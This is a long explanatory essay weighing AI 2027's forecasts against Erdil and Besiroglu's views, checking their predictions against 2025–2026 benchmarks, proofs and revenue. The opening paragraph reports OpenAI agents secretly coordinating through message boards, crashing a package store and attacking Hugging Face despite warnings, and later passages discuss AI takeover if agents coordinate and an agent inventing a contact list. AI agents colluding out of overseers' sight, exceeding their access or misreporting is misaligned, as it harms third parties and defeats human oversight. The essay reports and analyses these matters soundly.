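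The weeks before the attack also resemble the scenario's branch point in some ways. OpenAI says agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June an alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were using a message board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. After the agents crashed the package store on 4 July, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew of and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents had a new message board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know how significant the messages were, so this wasn't the deliberate gamble that OpenBrain takes.

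### Could anyone lock in their values?

Another fear is that whoever controls the first superintelligence could fix its values for millions of years. Erdil told Patel that nothing like this had ever happened. He thought people imagine a single AI with one stable goal, and forget that many AIs would compete, fail to coordinate and change over time. Besiroglu added that even digital information doesn't last, since old web links often stop working.

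Patel suggested that lock-in would become more likely once there was little technology left to discover, because new technology drives social change. Besiroglu agreed that change would slow down then, but he didn't see what anyone could do about lock-in now. He argued that people in the 1500s couldn't have planned to improve today's world, and he expected far more change before that point than there has been since the 1500s.

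Patel cited the British abolitionists as people who had improved the distant future. Erdil thought slavery ended mainly because industrial economies made it inefficient, and noted that Russia freed its serfs in the 1860s without British pressure. Patel replied that about 20% of people under Roman rule were slaves, and that a historian he had interviewed attributed this to how advanced the Roman economy was. If economic incentives determine whether slavery persists, they could also favour digital workers that suffer. Erdil advised training present AIs to dislike suffering and building institutions that could respond later. That advice makes sense only if today's training has some lasting effect, which is also why Kokotajlo wants the public to see what values companies give their AIs.

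### Plans, pauses and the cost of delay

Erdil expected detailed plans for an intelligence explosion to be obsolete by the time anyone needed them. He told Patel that before the Second World War, the British government expected bombing to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties in the first two or three weeks. By his account, Britain had fewer in six years. Bombers were easy to shoot down by day and inaccurate at night, and firefighters put out many of the fires. He said the forecast was off by two orders of magnitude, which matches the difference in rate between the same number of casualties in three weeks and in six years, about a factor of a hundred.

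Patel objected that 84,000 people died in one night of firebombing in Tokyo. The British forecast was therefore badly wrong about speed but much less wrong about how destructive bombing could become. The example also doesn't show that preparing was useless, since Erdil himself gave firefighters some of the credit, and a country that expects air raids has good reason to train them.

When Patel asked why Mechanize wanted to automate work as fast as possible, Besiroglu estimated that people might give up tens of trillions of dollars of consumption to bring automation forward by a year. Erdil's estimate was much larger. He supposed that each year of delay might cost the lives of 100 million people alive today, perhaps even 200 million, and said that people sometimes value a life at as much as $10 million:

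100 million deaths × $10 million = $1,000 trillion

The calculation assumes that AI would prevent the deaths as soon as it arrived. About 60 million people a year now die from all causes, so even ending death altogether wouldn't yet save 100 million a year. The $10 million figure is based on what people in rich countries will pay to reduce their risk of dying. Average output per person worldwide is roughly a sixth of America's. If the value of a life is scaled in proportion, 60 million deaths come to about $100 trillion, a tenth of Erdil's figure and much closer to Besiroglu's. Valuing every life equally instead is reasonable, but it is a moral choice.

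The most important premise is that delay wouldn't reduce the risk of disaster. Erdil said that opposing a speed-up required caring about the long-run future and believing that present actions could predictably affect it. But the 100 million lives lost to a year's delay would be only 1.25% of the 8 billion people now alive. The delay would save more of those people than it lost if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 1.25 percentage points. That is a sixteenth of Alexander's 20%, and the comparison counts only people who are already alive.

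Erdil doubted that delay would achieve even that. He thought 20 years of research with a fixed amount of compute would teach people little about alignment, just as researchers limited to 2016 levels of compute would have discovered none of what later proved useful. He said it wasn't obvious whether going faster made disaster more or less likely, so he preferred to have the benefits sooner.

His example is a good reason not to stop before capable models exist, but it is much less relevant to a pause afterward, when researchers could study the models they had. METR's investigators learned a great deal about OpenAI's agents from existing records, without a larger model. The delay in AI 2027's safer ending also lasts a couple of months, not 20 years.

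### How much can reasoning achieve?

Besiroglu thought much of the disagreement came down to how much anyone can work out by reasoning, without contact with the world. If reasoning is powerful, AIs in a data centre can make enormous progress by thinking, and people can usefully plan for that now. Otherwise, the AIs need experiments and customers, and policies based on today's wargames will later look silly.

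This fits the forecasts well. Kokotajlo expects superintelligences to learn more from each experiment, and his team ran tabletop exercises to prepare the scenario. But the two halves of Besiroglu's question can have different answers. If superintelligences reason far better than the people trying to predict them, planning would be both urgent and unreliable. Erdil and Besiroglu also rely on reasoning, since nobody has observed the growth, wages or medical advances they expect from full automation.

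On policy, all four guests saw some value in being able to respond to surprises. Erdil wanted better institutions and more flexibility rather than a detailed plan. Alexander and Kokotajlo agreed with Patel that classical liberalism was a good guide when so much was uncertain, and their transparency rules would be useful even if the AI 2027 scenario turned out to be wrong.

Doubt about the power of reasoning is also a weak reason to go faster. If people learn mostly by seeing what happens, they need time to notice and correct mistakes. For example, OpenAI detected its agents' suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

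## What has happened on the tests the guests named?

Both pairs made claims to Patel that can now be checked. Kokotajlo and Erdil predicted what AIs would be able to do on a computer by the end of 2025, and Besiroglu named results that would persuade him full automation was much closer. Other claims described AI as it was in April 2025. These are also worth checking because the guests used them as evidence of how far AI still had to go.

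### Clicking, booking and planning a party

Kokotajlo told Patel that by the end of 2025 AIs would mostly have stopped making basic mouse-click errors, but still wouldn't be able to work alone for long. He had been watching Claude Plays Pokémon, a public stream of Anthropic's model playing an old Nintendo game. Claude sometimes failed to recognise its own character. Patel then asked about organising an office happy hour, which he thought would take a person about 30 minutes. Kokotajlo expected that an agent could "kind of do that", but would make mistakes funny enough to go viral.

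Tests of computer use usually score whole tasks, so they measure clicking only indirectly. OSWorld, one of the best known, consists of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. OpenAI's Operator completed 38% of them in January 2025. In November, Anthropic reported 66% for Claude Opus 4.5 on a corrected version of the test, not far below the 72% that people scored on the original. An AI that often missed buttons could hardly have scored so well, so Kokotajlo was probably right about clicking. Opus 4.5 still failed a third of the tasks, even though most are short, and that fits the other half of his forecast.

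An event similar to the party he predicted happened earlier than he expected. In June 2025, agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the nonprofit Sage, organised a storytelling event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended. The match isn't exact, because an office happy hour also involves ordering and paying for food. But the agents did work "unreliably", as he had said they would. They relied on a human volunteer to host the event and wasted hours on a contact list that one of them had made up.

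Erdil said in April 2025 that AIs couldn't book a flight properly. Patel asked how much it would change his mind if they could by the end of 2026, and Erdil answered that they would probably manage it by the end of 2025. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could book a flight under supervision by working through a travel site in its own browser and asking the user to approve the purchase. Whether AIs could do it "properly" by December depends on how much checking one allows, and the evidence about how often it worked is mostly anecdotal.

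The two men made almost the same forecast for 2025, that agents would handle simple errands but fail at anything longer, even though their dates for AGI were about seventeen years apart. Getting 2025 right therefore gives neither much of an advantage. Erdil had also said in advance that an agent that could book flights would not change his view, because nobody's job consists of booking flights.

### A game nobody has written about

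Patel asked Besiroglu and Erdil what would convince them that AI had made its last big breakthrough. Besiroglu said it would be "a substantial update" if an AI could download a new game from Steam, the online games shop, and play it to the end. The game would have to come out after the model's training data ended, with no tutorials or earlier versions that the model could have read about. Erdil had brought up the same test a few minutes earlier and thought AI was still very far from passing it.

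Patel offered two counterexamples. The first was that AIs had won at StarCraft, which takes sustained planning, but Erdil said this was a single narrow environment. The second was that Claude was playing Pokémon Red without special training. Erdil found this interesting because Claude got stuck for 48 hours in a cave called Mount Moon, even though it had read a great deal about the game and could probably have told a stuck player how to get through.

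Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue the following month. An independent programmer had built software that gave it a map and other information about the game, and Pokémon is one of the most thoroughly documented games, so the result doesn't meet Besiroglu's main condition. In November 2025, Google DeepMind showed SIMA 2, an agent that could follow instructions in commercial games it hadn't trained on, including the Viking survival game ASKA. Following instructions for a few minutes is much easier than working out what to do for 20 hours.

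The closest published test is probably ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out by experimenting what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of the games. The games used for official scores are not public, so no one can have written a guide to them. The score depends on whether the AI finishes each game and how many moves it needs compared with people, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that it completed 60% of the games.

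At launch, the best AI scored 0.5%. The foundation reported 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September it published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, from the same day. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it keeps in memory. The foundation compares models using the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use its own developer's features for managing a long history, in this case OpenAI's.

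The lower figure is the right one for comparing Astra with other models, but the higher one seems more relevant to Besiroglu's question. He asked what an AI system could do, and a company selling a remote worker would include any memory software that helped. He had also listed very long contexts among the abilities AI still lacked, and better handling of the history accounted for the gap of more than 37 points between the two figures on these games.

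ARC-AGI-3 meets his condition about novelty better than almost any commercial game could, but it matches his other conditions much less well. A game from Steam may run in real time, in three dimensions, for dozens of hours, with menus, dialogue and an inventory to manage, and a mistake in the second hour may only matter in the tenth. It seems fair to say that AIs can now work out unfamiliar rules, which Erdil had doubted, but that nobody has shown one finishing the kind of game Besiroglu described.

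### OpenAI's revenue

Besiroglu also said he would change his mind if OpenAI earned a lot more money. Patel suggested $100 billion, and said a contract would treat OpenAI as having reached AGI at that figure. Besiroglu said that wouldn't be a huge update, because it already seemed fairly likely, "maybe a 40 percent chance". He would need to see something like $500 billion. He gave no date for either figure, so the 40% forecast can't be checked until OpenAI reaches $100 billion or fails.

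Patel objected that if people pay $100 billion for a system, it must be achieving goals they care about, whereas AlphaZero was never going to earn that much. Erdil replied that people pay trillions for oil. He is right that a large market alone doesn't show that a product will transform the economy, but he gave revenue much more weight when he extrapolated Nvidia's sales to forecast automation.

Reports of OpenAI's revenue in autumn 2026 differ. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put its annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion at the end of September, citing people familiar with the finances. A later Wall Street Journal story, carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), put it at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. The Journal's sources blamed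 a weak reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. Reuters could not verify that report, but its own source had also given a figure of $50 billion for September, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*.

These annualised figures combine current subscriptions with a projection of recent usage over a full year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports, from another anonymous source, that actual revenue for the third quarter was $10 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier.

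OpenAI's revenue is therefore about half the amount that wouldn't impress Besiroglu and a tenth of the $500 billion that would. If it kept tripling every year, it would reach $500 billion around the beginning of 2029, but it could take far longer if the two flat months are the start of a slowdown.

In April 2025 Besiroglu gave OpenAI less than an even chance of reaching $100 billion a year in revenue, but Anthropic may get there first. It reported about $17 billion for the same quarter, up around 47% from the previous one. Another quarter of similar growth would take it to $25 billion, or $100 billion a year. The two companies' combined revenue of $27 billion a quarter already comes to more than $100 billion a year, though this total is rough because they have counted revenue differently.

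### Why had models that know so much discovered nothing?

Patel asked both pairs why language models, which were trained on everything ever written on the internet, hadn't made a single discovery by connecting different fields. He argued that a person who remembered that much would surely notice such connections. His example was a researcher who saw that magnesium deficiency had effects in the brain similar to those of a migraine, which led to magnesium as a treatment.

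Alexander told Patel that people can't do this at will either. The words "happy", "hapless" and "perhaps" all come from an old root meaning luck. The connection seems obvious once someone points it out, but hardly any English speaker notices it. Checking a connection is easy, but finding one means searching an astronomical number of combinations. Patel replied that people sometimes succeed. The anthropologist David Anthony inferred from shared words for wheels and horses that many peoples of India and Europe inherited their languages from one group, about a decade before genetic evidence supported him.

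Alexander thought Anthony had succeeded through years of work and good heuristics, the rules of thumb that tell an expert which ideas to try. He expected AI to need something similar, as a chess engine does when it picks a few moves to examine from an enormous number. He thought software could make a model compare many pairs of facts, write down the promising ones and examine them further, but he didn't think anyone had tried this.

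Kokotajlo had three suggestions: build such software, make the models bigger, or train them for the task. He thought the last was the most important. Predicting the next word of a text does little to reward a model for noticing new connections, and when an AI can't do something, it's often because nobody trained it to. He admitted that training for scientific discovery would be very hard to set up. Patel said this was perhaps a reason to expect AGI later. Kokotajlo answered that in AI 2027 the AIs tackle this problem only after automating coding.

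Erdil was less impressed by the models. He told Patel that they solve problems by knowing an enormous amount, such as a theorem from 1850 that happens to apply, whereas people who know less have to be creative. He had never seen a reasoning model come up with a mathematical concept that a mathematician would find even slightly interesting. An idea small enough for a puzzle column in a Sunday magazine would have counted, as would noticing that an object in one field looks like an object in another. Patel pointed out that reasoning models had existed for only six months. Besiroglu thought that was a long time, since the models had produced vastly more mathematical text in those months than any mathematician could.

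### What AI has proved since

The kind of system Alexander described appeared within weeks. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose programs and an automatic scorer keeps the best. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. In July, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the contest's problems already had known solutions. In October, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, but it had found existing solutions in published papers, which was still useful.

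Results on famous open problems followed in 2026. In July, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that had been open for more than 50 years. In *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026), the mathematician Noga Alon says the proof was surprisingly short. In early October, OpenAI published a large collection of proofs by an unreleased model. Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

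The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker claim about where the zeros can lie, and the generalised versions extend both claims to a family of related functions.

Many of the new proofs depend on Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of an argument. Lean doesn't check whether the statement being proved matches the original problem, so a person has to confirm that.

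| Result | Announced in 2026 | What others had confirmed by early December | Where the ideas come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised quasi-Riemann hypothesis (OpenAI) | 6 October | Experts have worked through the proof | Largely familiar ideas, newly combined |
| No Landau–Siegel zeros (OpenAI) | Early October | Mathematicians have produced simpler proofs, with AI help | Later versions use more classical tools |
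| Yang–Mills theory exists; the mass gap is still open (OpenAI) | 26 October | Five outside physicists matched the Lean code to the problem | A method from the 1980s |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | 20 November | Two Lean groups certified both statement and proof | Not yet understood |
| A calm fluid can reach infinite speed under the Navier–Stokes equations (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster) | 20 November | Nothing conclusive; a numerical certificate was unreleased in late November | Not yet clear |

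The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines long. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two tools confirmed that the theorem matched the standard Lean statement of the hypothesis, and separate programs then checked the proof. This verification covers only the classical hypothesis, although Alpöge also claims the generalised one. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team cut the code to about 76,000 lines and also found it correct.

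Alpöge contributed a good deal to this proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes how he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, some of which Alpöge admits he can't yet explain. He expects most of the argument to become unnecessary once someone finds an easier route.

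AI has solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. It is harder to say whether it has invented a concept. The quasi-Riemann proof is the best test case because human experts have unpacked it, unlike other recent AI proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Jonathan Keating of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the proof uses many things people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. The Yang–Mills proof likewise extends a programme that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s.

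Both proofs draw on vast knowledge, which is how Erdil said models work. But he had also said that models didn't recombine that knowledge in interesting ways, and Keating describes such a recombination. Erdil was right about the method but seems to have greatly underestimated what it could achieve.

The Riemann proof may go further. In March 2026 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, told Patel that a proof would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unrelated areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Keating's first impression is that Claude's proof has completely different ingredients from the quasi-Riemann one. Kevin Buzzard, who helped to verify Claude's proof, says mathematicians know that it is correct but don't know what the proof is. James Maynard of Oxford thinks it is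 too early to tell whether it contains a conceptual breakthrough or a very large amount of existing mathematics.

Erdil's standard was much lower than a breakthrough, and AI has arguably met it. After OpenAI proved that Landau–Siegel zeros (zeros of certain functions unusually far from where they should be) don't exist, mathematicians competed to simplify the proof. Ben Green of Oxford found a new version by talking to GPT-6 Astra. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Tao called it particularly elegant and that Green claimed no human originality for it. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, reworked Green's version with AI help and shortened it to three pages. An elegant proof is certainly of some interest to mathematicians, though it isn't a concept in the sense that negative numbers or the zeta function are.

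Kokotajlo's and Alexander's answers have held up fairly well, at least for mathematics. Alexander's distinction between finding and checking explains why progress came first in mathematics. A model can propose thousands of bad arguments as long as Lean rejects them. Lean also provides the automatic check that Kokotajlo thought would be hard to build for science in general.

But Patel's example was a migraine treatment, and no tool like Lean can verify that a treatment works. The proofs also don't show that AI could invent a useful research programme without a mathematician to set the problem. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability doesn't extend far beyond subjects like mathematics and coding, and that an AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

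In the first interview, Patel also concluded that if AIs know everything and lack only the intelligence to use it, they should pull far ahead of people as soon as they gain that intelligence. Kokotajlo agreed and said AI 2027 hardly took this into account, so it might be too slow in that respect. A sudden run of proofs came about 18 months after both pairs of guests discussed why there had been no discoveries at all, and it looks like a limited case of what Patel described.

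### Does AI speed up AI research?

Patel's anonymous researcher reported saving at least 24 hours a week in unfamiliar areas, but only four to eight in areas he knew well. On a 50-hour week, saving 24 hours means finishing 74 hours' work, a speed-up of 48%. Saving four to eight hours gives a speed-up of 8% to 16%.

Patel was surprised that the AI helped more with work that was less like autocompletion. Kokotajlo's explanation was that much of the work in an unfamiliar area is looking up things a language model has already read. If so, the researcher was saving study time, which is valuable but may not lead to more discoveries. Erdil doubted the whole claim and told Patel that the data he was seeing didn't show so much acceleration.

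METR published strong evidence for that doubt three months later. It recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each of 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but they took 19% longer with it and afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The trial tested work on familiar code, where Patel's researcher had reported the smaller benefit, so it doesn't refute his claim about unfamiliar areas. But it shows that people can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them, or whether it saves any, so a researcher's estimate of his own savings is poor evidence without measurements.

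METR ran a follow-up with newer tools and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but neither result clearly differed from zero. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some programmers had refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and others left out the tasks they most wanted to use it for. Their reluctance suggests that the tools had improved, although the first trial showed that programmers can misjudge how much AI helps them.

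AI companies now report much greater use of AI in their own research. Anthropic rates how independently Claude carries out different parts of the company's research and development. By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, still under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is an obvious weakness. The company also looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of AI development and didn't find one.

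These findings are compatible. If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took people no time, and they spent the saved hours on the rest, the company would get its work done about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). On the same assumption, Claude would have to lead half the work to double the speed. The actual gain is probably smaller, because people have to supervise Claude and experiments take as long as before.

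The lack of a doubling doesn't clearly contradict AI 2027 either. The scenario has AI making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, and it reaches a multiplier of 5 only with the superhuman coder in March 2027. A test that can rule out a doubling is weak evidence about a speed-up of 1.5 times, but the result does count against the idea that the much larger speed-ups had already begun.

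OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks show that its agents are improving quickly, but OpenAI would need to compare research teams with and without the agents to show how much faster its research goes. An agent that fails more than half the time, as OpenAI's did in October on tasks of two to four hours, can still save a researcher effort if its failures are easy to spot. If they aren't, checking its work may take longer than doing the task.

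So Erdil had good reason to be sceptical in April 2025. Some acceleration is likely by late 2026, but nobody has published a convincing measurement of how much. Besiroglu made a related forecast that nobody can check yet. He told Patel that if AGI arrived in 2027, the likelihood of a software-only explosion would be "quite high". Computing power could not grow much in so little time, so the progress would have to come from software.

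### How the AI 2027 authors graded themselves

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project published a review of AI 2027's predictions for 2025. The project concluded that the progress it could measure had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, at which a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. It also concluded that most of the scenario's descriptions of events were on track.

Scores on two benchmarks rose more slowly than AI 2027 predicted. It predicted that by the middle of 2025 agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, the coding test, and 65% on OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified in August 2025, and no model had reached 85% by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the predicted OSWorld score in November, several months late.

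This is a self-assessment, and the team had some freedom in choosing which statements to grade and judging whether events matched them. That freedom matters least for benchmark scores, which anyone can look up, and most for the descriptions. AI 2027 describes the agents of 2025 as impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice, and Erdil could have written much the same. The team did conclude that progress on its numerical predictions was well below the pace AI 2027 predicted, which makes the review more credible.

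No one has published a comparable grading of Erdil and Besiroglu's views, partly because they made so few dated predictions. Kokotajlo and Alexander took a greater risk by making numerical predictions for 2025, and missing some of them by a few months is a respectable result. But those predictions came from extending existing trends, so the grades can't show whether AIs will speed up research as much as they do in the scenario's version of 2027.

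## What did each side concede, and how have their forecasts moved?

The 2025 results don't favour either pair, so the guests' admissions and the changes to their forecast dates are better guides to the weak points in each case.

### Admissions by the AI 2027 authors

In the most striking admission, Alexander put the chance that events would move as fast as the scenario at only about 20%, and he attributed that pace to Kokotajlo. He told Patel that he was defending it against an imagined sceptic who ruled it out completely. A 20% chance is enough to answer that sceptic, and it would give a government that believed it good reason to prepare. But it also means Alexander expected events to move more slowly, so the interview doesn't show two people independently endorsing the scenario's pace.

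Kokotajlo doubts the multiplier of 5 for superhuman coders, but lowering that multiplier alone would slow the explosion only modestly. If it started at 2.5 and still reached 25, his team's formula would give seven and a half months for the first step instead of just under five. Halving all the multipliers would double the length of the whole chain, from about ten months to about 20.

He also conceded that the AIs might take 18 months to organise themselves instead of six. The extra year would be several times longer than the couple of months that separate the scenario's two endings, and would give governments and the public more time to respond. But it might also give the Chinese rival time to catch up, so the pressure to race wouldn't necessarily ease.

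Kokotajlo gave up almost nothing on nanotechnology. He told Patel his argument would still work if nanobots took 100 years. But the argument then depends heavily on how soon robots and factories can run without people, and he and Patel were about eleven years apart on that.

More seriously, Lifland admitted to AXRP that the team had tried to write a good ending that would still work if making the AIs safe took longer than two or three months, but couldn't find one in which the international politics seemed realistic. The scenario's safer ending is therefore poor evidence that a short slowdown would be enough. Lifland said the people in it succeed without ever having enough time to be confident that their methods are working. He also thought the particular goals the AIs develop in the story were perhaps 10% or 20% likely, but this matters less because many other goals would be just as dangerous.

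### Admissions by Erdil and Besiroglu

Besiroglu told Patel that the logic of the software loop "seems fine", accepting that an explosion was possible in principle. The remaining dispute was about quantities, mainly the returns to research effort and how well extra thinking can make up for scarce compute.

He also called the data on compute "really just quite poor". It therefore can't show whether the speed-up has a low ceiling, as Besiroglu argued, or a high one, as Kokotajlo did. This is a problem for both, but slightly more for Besiroglu, because he claimed that a known bottleneck would stop the explosion.

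Erdil granted that self-sustaining growth could in principle need much less than the whole world economy, so his case for broad automation rests on its being more efficient. Efficiency is a good reason to expect companies to automate broadly, but a weaker reason to expect it of the governments that make many of the decisions in AI 2027, because governments in an arms race may pay a great deal to get something sooner.

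He also agreed that AIs doing most of the world's work could probably take over if they wanted to and coordinated. His case therefore depends on what AIs will want and what they would gain, and the attack on Hugging Face has weakened his evidence about how they behave.

When Patel asked about the long-run future, Erdil conceded that one person's peculiar preferences could have much more influence if there were a software-only singularity. Much of his calm about concentrated power therefore depends on his view that such a singularity is unlikely.

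### Why an early AGI would change Besiroglu's mind

Besiroglu thought a software-only singularity would be quite likely if AGI arrived in 2027. Patel replied that he had been treating the date of AGI and the chance of an intelligence explosion as independent. The two are linked, because an early AGI would be evidence for the mechanism Besiroglu doubted.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose someone gives a 15% chance to the idea that software alone can drive extremely fast progress. If the idea is right, they think there is a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, and if it is wrong, only 1%. Their overall chance of AGI by then is 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.85 × 0.01, or about 5%. If AGI does arrive, the probability that the idea is right rises to

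0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0085) ≈ 84%

So Besiroglu could consistently think a software explosion unlikely overall but likely if AGI arrived in 2027. He hadn't conceded that either the explosion or AGI in 2027 was probable.

Lifland reasons similarly. He told AXRP that if AIs automated coding within a year, that would suggest the step had taken relatively little compute and algorithmic progress, and that the remaining steps to superintelligence would probably take less too. He therefore expects early dates and fast takeoffs to go together.

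This makes the disagreement about dates more important, because Besiroglu and Erdil's reassuring picture mainly describes what happens if AGI comes late. If AGI arrives sooner than Besiroglu expects, things will probably also change faster afterwards than he expects, and people would have little time to adjust when they were least prepared. Erdil himself says the risks would look different in that case too.

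Early AGI would make an intelligence explosion more likely, but it wouldn't prove that research yields enough progress to sustain one. AGI could arrive early because very little was missing, perhaps a better way to train agents, and a shortage of compute could still slow further progress.

Patel has repeatedly changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. His indecision isn't evidence for either side, but it is understandable because the result depends so much on a few quantities that nobody has measured well.

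### The 2023 dialogue

Kokotajlo and Erdil had already debated their dates in writing. Habryka, Cotra and colleagues published the three-hour exchange, *AI Timelines*, on the forum LessWrong on 10 November 2023. Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy also took part. Her earlier report had estimated how much compute it would take to build AI that transforms the economy.

Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Their medians were four, 13 and 40 years away, respectively. The question was about what AI could do, so slow adoption by employers wouldn't push the date back.

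Cotra and Kokotajlo started from the same kind of model. It estimates how much training compute AGI would need, reduces that amount as algorithms improve, and predicts when somebody will have enough. Kokotajlo's estimate of the compute needed was a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's. He expected developers to do most of the training on very short tasks, such as predicting the next word, and to add a small number of long ones. As an illustration, he suggested 100 trillion short examples and at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds (about 12 days) each.

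Cotra thought this would take more compute and more work. Models were still bad at learning new things from a few examples, and they often failed on unusual inputs. She expected developers to solve both problems, but doubted they would within four years. She argued that when a forecast is that short, uncertainty about almost anything makes a later date more likely, because there is little room for things to go faster. Erdil asked why the same didn't apply to 20 years. She replied that there are many more examples of whole societies making difficult changes in 20 years than in four.

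They also disagreed about whether transformative AI would arrive while companies could still enlarge their training runs simply by spending more on available chips. Kokotajlo thought it probably would, while Cotra thought it would probably come later, when growth depended on expanding the whole chip industry.

Erdil was less sure that the compute model was the right one. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think Tom Davidson's version of it had captured most of what mattered. If he had been sure of the model, he would have more or less agreed with Cotra's forecast. If it was wrong in some important way, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait.

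This came from a general distrust of arguments with extraordinary conclusions, and of his own ability to find their flaws. Habryka and colleagues use Hofstadter's law to summarise his objection to Kokotajlo's date. The law is a joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for the law. Kokotajlo thought this was no reason to discount a trend. He argued that people make overoptimistic plans, but nobody halves the slope of Moore's law to correct for that.

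Kokotajlo admitted one mistake of this kind. He had assumed that at least one laboratory would eagerly pursue the fastest route to AGI, and he now thought tedious practical work and a lack of conviction might hold the laboratories back. But he expected this to delay AGI by only a few years. Later changes to his forecast suggest he still hadn't allowed quite enough for the delay.

All three agreed that evidence of much better transfer learning would substantially shorten their timelines, for example an AI trained on one genre of video game that could very quickly learn another. Besiroglu proposed a closely related test to Patel in 2025, using an unfamiliar game from Steam. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 is probably closest to the evidence they had in mind, although the benchmark's small puzzles differ less from each other than commercial games do.

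### A possible bet

In the comments on *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo described a bet that he and Erdil had worked out over dinner. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who doesn't write code, but he had many ideas for machine-learning experiments. He expected that within four years AI assistants would probably be able to build and run most of them, while he only designed the experiments and interpreted the results. He said Erdil thought this probably wouldn't happen within 15 years. At the end of the fourth year, one of them would move towards the other's view, depending on whether AI assistants could do this.

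The four years end in late 2027. OpenAI's research agents weren't yet reliable enough in October 2026 to settle the question, particularly for a user who can't check the code. But it would be surprising if agents still couldn't do this kind of work in 2038, so Erdil's side of the bet now looks much weaker than it did in 2023.

### Cotra and Erdil moved earlier

Cotra later wrote in the same comments that her timelines had become substantially shorter. Her main reason was that AI performance on tasks lasting a few hours had improved almost twice as fast as she had expected, and that people seemed to be using the new abilities in real work. She said her new view was close to that of another commenter, who had placed himself about halfway between her old forecast and Kokotajlo's. He meant the geometric mean, so 4 and 13 years would give about seven.

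She wrote that her timelines would have matched Kokotajlo's if AI assistants could also book flights, reserve restaurants and do simple shopping well enough for her to use them. She had expected such assistants to arrive before AIs could do coding tasks lasting an hour or more, but the coding ability came first. Kokotajlo gave the lack of assistants hardly any weight, because he didn't think AIs had to master such errands before they could automate research.

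Erdil's forecast moved the most. In November 2023 he predicted forty years, which meant 2063. In April 2025 he told Patel 2045, for the slightly harder milestone of AI doing literally everything that can be done remotely.

An exchange in the comments that appears to involve Erdil may help explain why. Someone asked whether his median for automating all remote work was 2055. Responding to the evidence of faster progress, he apparently replied that mathematics and revenue had advanced two or three times as fast as he expected, while long-context coherence and agency had stayed roughly on trend. He therefore shortened his forecast by less than the progress in mathematics alone would suggest. This is consistent with what he told Patel, since coherence and agency were the abilities he thought AI still lacked.

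The change in his median also exaggerates how much his view of the next decade changed. In 2023 he gave the compute model a 50% chance of being right, and if it was, he roughly shared Cotra's median of 2036. That alone implies about a 25% chance by 2036. In his 2025 essay, he put the chance of full automation within ten years at around 30%. His odds for the mid-2030s had barely risen, but when probability is spread thinly over many decades, a modest change can move the median by many years.

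### Kokotajlo and Lifland moved later

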